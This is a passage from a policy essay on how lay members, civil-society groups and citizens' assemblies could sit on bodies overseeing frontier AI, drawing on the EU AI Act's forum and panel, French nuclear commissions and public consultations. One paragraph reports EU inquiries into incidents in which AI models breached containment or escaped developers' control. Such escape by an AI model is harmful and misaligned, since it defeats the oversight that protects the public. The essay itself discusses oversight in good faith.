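A French commission covers at least the area of the plant's emergency plan, which now extends 20 kilometres from a power station, so its members live with the risk they are asking about. The risks of a frontier model are not concentrated around one place in this way. A commission could meet near a data centre, but people there are more likely to worry about noise, water and electricity than about the dangers AISI tests for.

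A British commission would therefore have to be national, more like France's High Committee than a CLI. It would lose some of the pressure that comes from neighbours who turn up every year, but it could recover a little by holding its public meetings with people affected by an incident. Burnham told MPs in November that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. He said that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence of stolen personal data, but people who rely on the department for their income might well want to know whether AISI had tested for that kind of attack.

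The companies are a bigger difficulty. EDF belongs to the French state, can't move its reactors and needs the regulator's approval to keep running them, so the French Parliament could order it to answer questions. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and a British law that demanded too much might lead them to share less with AISI. The commission's rights should therefore apply first to AISI, which is part of the government and has to obey. Rights against developers could follow if the British Parliament passed a licensing law.

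Other countries' institutes also hold some of the results. In February 2026 the international network of institutes was still discussing what information its members should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). France has set a small precedent by giving German, Swiss and other neighbours seats on the commissions at border sites. Canada's or Australia's institute could likewise send an observer to the British commission. Joint reports like the one on Kimi K3 may also be harder for one government to suppress, because a second government has a copy.

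AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. A French commission has ten years between reviews of a reactor, while Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview in about nine weeks. Two meetings a year would be far too few to follow individual models, and a repeat test might take six months to organise and report on. The register would be the main source of information between meetings, because AISI's staff would update it as they worked. A late repeat test could still show whether AISI's method was sound, which matters because AISI reuses many of its tests on the next model.

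The speed of AI development would help in one respect, because a finding about a model often stops being dangerous within a year, once the developer has fixed the weakness or a newer model can openly do the same thing. A nuclear secret can stay dangerous for decades, since the plant's layout stays the same. AISI could review each withheld result every six months and publish it once the danger had passed. The commission could ask about any result still withheld after the second review.

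## Civil-society seats compared with lay seats in AI oversight

A British commission modelled on the French ones would have seats for both organisations and lay members, and a minister looking for savings might ask why it needed both. A consumer group has staff who can read AISI's reports in working hours, while a lay member has a few days a month and nobody to help. The minister might also ask whether a mini-public, which meets for only a few weekends, could replace either.

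### One draft report and three kinds of reader

Suppose AISI has tested a chatbot that many teenagers use for companionship. According to the draft summary, the chatbot gave dangerous advice about self-harm in 1 of every 200 test conversations.

A children's charity would know from its helpline how teenagers talk about self-harm, and might notice that the testers' questions sound like an adult's. Few others could spot that. Its delegate speaks for the charity, which picked her and can replace her.

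A lay member, who speaks only for herself, might ask what the draft's figure of 1 in 200 means for one child. An engineer could then calculate that a teenager who has 100 conversations has about a 39% chance of getting dangerous advice at least once, if each conversation carries the same independent risk. That is much more alarming than the figure in the draft, and the lay member needed no research to prompt the calculation.

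A mini-public would be no use at this point, because recruiting one takes months. But it could have decided the year before whether AISI should publish such a figure while the developer is still working on a fix.

| | Organisation's seat | Lay seat | Mini-public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the holder speaks for | The organisation's members or cause | Nobody else | Nobody else, though the whole group roughly reflects the population |
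| Who chooses the holder | The government picks the organisation, which usually picks its delegate | A minister or an appointments panel | A lottery, usually adjusted for age, sex, region and so on |
| Who can remove the holder | The organisation, or the government when the term ends | The minister, within any limits the law sets | Rarely anybody, since the group soon disbands |
| What the holder knows | One subject, often in depth | Ordinary life, and whatever earlier files have taught them | Ordinary life, and what the organisers' speakers covered |
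| Easiest way to capture it | Fund the organisation, or hint that it could lose its access | Appoint someone agreeable | Write the question and choose the speakers |
| Easiest way to ignore it | Thank it for its views | Rely on the lay member's deference to the experts | Wait until everyone has gone home |

### The EU's forum and its scientific panel

The EU has done more than any government to create formal seats around AI oversight, and it has given them to organisations and experts. It appointed its advisory forum and its scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

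The forum has 174 appointed members, whom the European Commission selected from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. It also has five permanent members, which are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards bodies. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but it limits appointments to stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI" (European Commission, *Article 67*), which rules out lay members.

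The EU AI Act Advisory Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and the following April a group of civil-society organisations and researchers, brought together by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), complained to the head of the AI Office that they still had no date for a first meeting (ECNL (2026)). According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the delay meant that the forum missed the guidelines on prohibited and high-risk uses of AI and the Omnibus law that amended the Act.

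ECNL also objects that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profit. That figure is limited evidence of imbalance because universities also count as non-commercial, though some non-profits are trade associations. ECNL has a member on the forum and an interest in a strong civil-society bloc there, but it is fair to ask, as ECNL does, whether the forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses".

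According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the forum first met on 19 June, then adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs on 16 November. One co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members. The other, an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office had begun enforcing the Act in August, more than three months before the forum had chairs or rules.

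In November members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, and reported back. The Commission's account mentions no formal opinion. Two-minute speeches from all 179 members would take almost six hours, so they will have to do most of their work in sub-groups.

The scientific panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms "in personal capacity". They include Yoshua Bengio, who also advises AISI. Most work in universities, and others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The European Commission allowed at most three members from any country and publishes their declarations of interest. Its call for applicants required members to stay independent of any AI provider throughout their term (European Commission (2025)). The forum has no such rule because it is partly meant to hear from AI companies.

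The panel has already had some effect. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

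Defining a breach of containment probably required specialists, but a layperson might have asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Lay members could have helped write that letter, and they might have added a question that the Commission's summary doesn't mention, such as whether anyone had told the people affected.

The two bodies also differ in how easily they can raise concerns unprompted. The expert panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The forum, which is made up of organisations, may prepare opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board. It could presumably raise other matters in its yearly report, but a warning there may arrive months late.

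The EU could add lay people without amending the Act. The forum may invite "experts and other stakeholders" to its meetings and set up sub-groups on specific questions. For example, it could invite ten lay readers to comment on draft advice about AI companions. They would have no vote, but the forum's members have no binding vote on the Commission's decisions either.

### American seats, and a count of lay ones

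The United States has a similar pattern with less legal structure. Congress provided for a National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 law. The committee advises the president on AI in general and does not oversee the testing centre. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members from universities, companies, non-profit groups and federal laboratories. The first 27, named in 2022, included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the director of a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. A secretary who doesn't want advice can leave seats empty as terms end, so the committee's influence depends on who is in office.

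The consortium that NIST set up for the testing centre has survived under a new name, but with a narrower, more technical purpose.

| Body | Members | What qualifies them | Seats reserved for lay members |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU advisory forum | 174, plus 5 permanent | Recognised expertise in AI, and a stake in it | 0 |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | Scientific or technical expertise, and independence from AI providers | 0 |
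| US National AI Advisory Committee | 27 at first | Expertise, from a range of sectors | 0 |
| NIST consortium | About 280 organisations | Technical capability | 0 |
| HFEA, for comparison | 12 in May 2026 | Lay status for most members | More than half |

None of these AI bodies grants licences, which partly explains the contrast with the HFEA. The contrast also reflects a choice, since some toxicology committees have lay members even though they advise and don't grant licences.

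### Citizens chosen by lot

The British experiment closest to frontier AI was the People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised alongside the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Eleven members of the public, chosen as a cross-section of the population, spent several days attending public events about AI and questioning speakers. Their recommendations included a global governing body with citizens on it, a British system that made citizens central to decisions, and a public programme to explain AI.

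The panel had little chance of changing the summit because governments issued their joint declaration on the summit's first day, before the panel had delivered its recommendations. Eleven people are also too few to reflect the range of views in a country. If one adult in 20 holds a certain view, a purely random panel of 11 has a 57% chance of including nobody who holds it. For an assembly of 100, the chance is below 1%. Organisers can balance a small panel by age or region, but not by opinions they haven't thought to ask about.

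Its clearest effect was on the people who took part. Some later joined a public advisory panel for Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran until 2025. Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* includes accounts from five members of that later panel, among them a full-time carer, a retired librarian who works in a café and a consultant who designs war games, of what they had learned. They had helped researchers design a cartoon strip explaining AI. They worried about AI's effect on young learners, about older people losing human contact and about how far South Asian communities would trust AI in healthcare. Some had grown more optimistic about AI and others more concerned, which is mild evidence that the organisers did not steer the group, since steering would probably have produced more agreement.

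The five who wrote the article were presumably among the keenest panel members, so they may not be typical. Their worries concern how people use AI, and most fall outside AISI's present remit. Their panel ended with the research programme, so a government department with a follow-up question would have had nobody to ask.

*Governing the Future*, published by the University of Edinburgh in 2026, recommends that the UK Government establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. The proposal came out of a one-day event that spring, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The 99 participants came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, called it a stakeholder assembly.

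Most of the people who concluded that the country needed a lay body had a professional interest in AI. This slightly strengthens the proposal, because many of them would lose influence to the new body. But they had only one day to examine an institution that would need a budget, a secretariat and a relationship with Parliament. The university also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, but people who feel that way may not want to give up six weekends to take part.

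A standing assembly whose members never changed would become another committee. Belgium's German-speaking community avoids this by combining a permanent council with temporary assemblies. Since 2019 the council has had 24 citizens, drawn from people who have served in earlier assemblies. It chooses topics for new assemblies, whose members are picked by a fresh lottery, and then checks what the regional parliament has done with their recommendations. A British version could have a permanent council for AI and call a new assembly once a year. The council would also remember what earlier assemblies had asked for, which a normal mini-public can't do.

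A proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), written before the EU's AI Act became law, goes much further and would give legislative power to a general assembly of citizens chosen by lot from around the world. A governance committee would carry out the assembly's decisions, and an international arbitration system would settle disputes.

The argument for choosing members by lot is that elites dominate existing parliaments, while ordinary people each see a different part of reality and together get a fuller picture. Experts would teach the assembly what it needed to know. This is a reasonable case for letting citizens deliberate about values, but a weaker one for technical rules, where many people may share the same mistake. The larger problem is that the authority would be a non-profit organisation that could not fine OpenAI or force it to hand over a model. The plan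 therefore relies on offering companies reasons to take part, and a company that disliked the assembly's rules could leave.

### What happens when there are no seats

Governments more often ask for written comments, which cost little and need no appointments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three such consultations. They listed the respondents, grouped them by how they described themselves, and compared the comments each government received with what it did next.

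| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks and benefits of models that anyone can download | A national AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for | 5 weeks in 2024 | 9 days in 2024 | 9 weeks in 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Sent by individuals | 74% | 1% | 36% of the 447 published |
| What followed | A report that mentioned the comments without showing their effect | A final roadmap six days later, with the same structure and content | A response that matched public concerns to planned measures |

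The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. In Colombia, the ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables. Its consultation may also have had more public attention because, while it was open, an inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

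Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries informed and consulted the public but were not responsive to it. The evidence is strong for Colombia, where six days was hardly enough time to read the comments and rewrite a national plan, although the ministry told the researchers that it had used the comments. The verdict seems harsh on Australia. Members of the public there asked for better oversight, and the government responded by giving experts seats on a temporary group on AI safeguards, which worked until September 2024. Officials explained how submissions had led them to set up the group.

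The figures for individuals also need careful reading. Colombia's form recorded people by the sector they worked in, so a teacher writing on her own behalf may be counted under academia. Aaronson and Moreno stress that under 1% of each population replied, but 1% of Australians would have meant about 260,000 submissions, too many for anyone to read. The bigger problem with consultations is that the people who reply already follow the subject. An assembly of 100 Australians chosen by lot would be smaller than the group of 510 who wrote in, but it would probably reflect the country better.

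*Lost in Translation* makes eight recommendations, including better education about AI, wider advertising, regular online town halls, more effort to reach under-represented groups, and officials who respond to what people say, but it does not recommend a permanent seat for the public. These measures would all help, but a government that ignored 510 submissions could also ignore a larger number. Once the consultation closes, the people who wrote in have no right to ask what became of their advice.

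### Staying power against independence

The best argument for giving seats to organisations is that they can respond to problems a lone lay member could do little about. When the Commission was late appointing the EU's forum, ECNL knew whom to write to and got more than 35 organisations and researchers to sign its letter. The Commission appointed the forum about five weeks later. The letter may not have hurried the appointments, which were probably well advanced, but it put the delay on record. A lone lay member waiting for an appointment letter could have done very little. Organisations can also go to court, brief journalists, and send someone else when their delegate is ill.

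The weakness of civil-society groups is that each has a narrow job. A children's charity has no particular view on biological weapons. A privacy group may oppose keeping records of what people ask a chatbot, even where those records would help police catch a poisoner, and a delegate who privately thought the trade-off worthwhile might not be free to vote for it. Giving seats to many such groups does not fully solve this, because some interests have no group to represent them.

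The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who each have a small stake in something tend not to organise, since joining takes time and money and they get the benefit whether they join or not. A few companies with a lot to lose will organise easily. Olson would expect a small extra chance of a catastrophic cyber-attack, spread over 70 million people, to lack a lobby.

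AI safety already has advocacy groups, such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, that campaign on little else. These groups tend to depend more on large donors than on a mass membership, so their existence shows that some people care a great deal but is little evidence of what everyone else would accept. Donors can also come from the industry, as they do for patient groups around American drug committees. A lay member has no donors and no employer that expects her to defend its published position.

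A lay member has no group behind her. If she says that the public would not tolerate a certain risk, the director can reasonably ask how she knows. A civil-society organisation can point to its members, though they may have joined for other reasons, and a mini-public can point to its selection by lottery. A report from a citizens' assembly or a public ranking of test priorities would help her answer.

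Confidentiality rules restrict civil-society delegates more than lay members. A delegate is useful largely because she can take a draft back to colleagues who know more than she does. If she signs a confidentiality agreement, she can't show it to them, and the charity has in effect lent the government an employee. The charity may even be worse off than before, because its staff can't criticise a decision without raising the question of what their delegate knew. A lay member has nobody to consult, so the same agreement restricts her much less. The EU seems to have reasoned similarly about the experts on its scientific panel, who sign declarations of confidentiality and sit as individuals rather than as representatives of their universities.

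### Matching the seat to the body

For an evaluator like AISI, two or three lay members are a better choice than civil-society organisations for any work involving unpublished results. Organisations would be more useful as sources of evidence. AISI could ask a children's charity for anonymised examples of how teenagers phrase their questions, and a bank's fraud team for recent scripts, without showing either a test result. That would improve the tests and leave the charity free to criticise the published report. Every few years, a mini-public could hear the evidence and say which risks worry its members most. Together, these three arrangements would probably cost less than one large advisory forum, and AISI could begin with the lay members.

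A regulator that decides on individual models should keep organisations off its voting panel. If an artists' union had a vote on whether a company could release an image generator while the union was suing that company, the company would appeal even if the union's delegate were scrupulously fair. Organisations could instead submit evidence on each application, as Genetic Alliance UK did in the Exeter embryo case, and challenge approvals they thought wrong.

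A reasonable argument against this is that employers' and workers' representatives helped the Health and Safety Executive set its limits on toxic substances. That worked partly because a factory has two obvious sides, and each had an organisation that could speak for it. It is hard to name two such sides for a general-purpose AI model, which might harm a patient, help a translator and put an illustrator out of work. If the regulator also licensed narrower products, such as software that ranks job applicants, seats for unions and employers would make more sense for those cases.

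At a standards body, by contrast, civil-society seats work better than lay seats, because organisations with paid staff can keep up with years of drafting and most lay people can't. The EU's forum could also help, since its members advise on standards and the three European standards bodies sit on it permanently. The Commission could ask it for an opinion before accepting each AI standard, which would give the 36 non-profit members a say while officials can still refuse the text. Some questions could go to a mini-public instead. For example, a hundred people chosen by lot could spend a weekend on how software should share out job interviews between men and women, and the engineers could write their conclusions into the standard.
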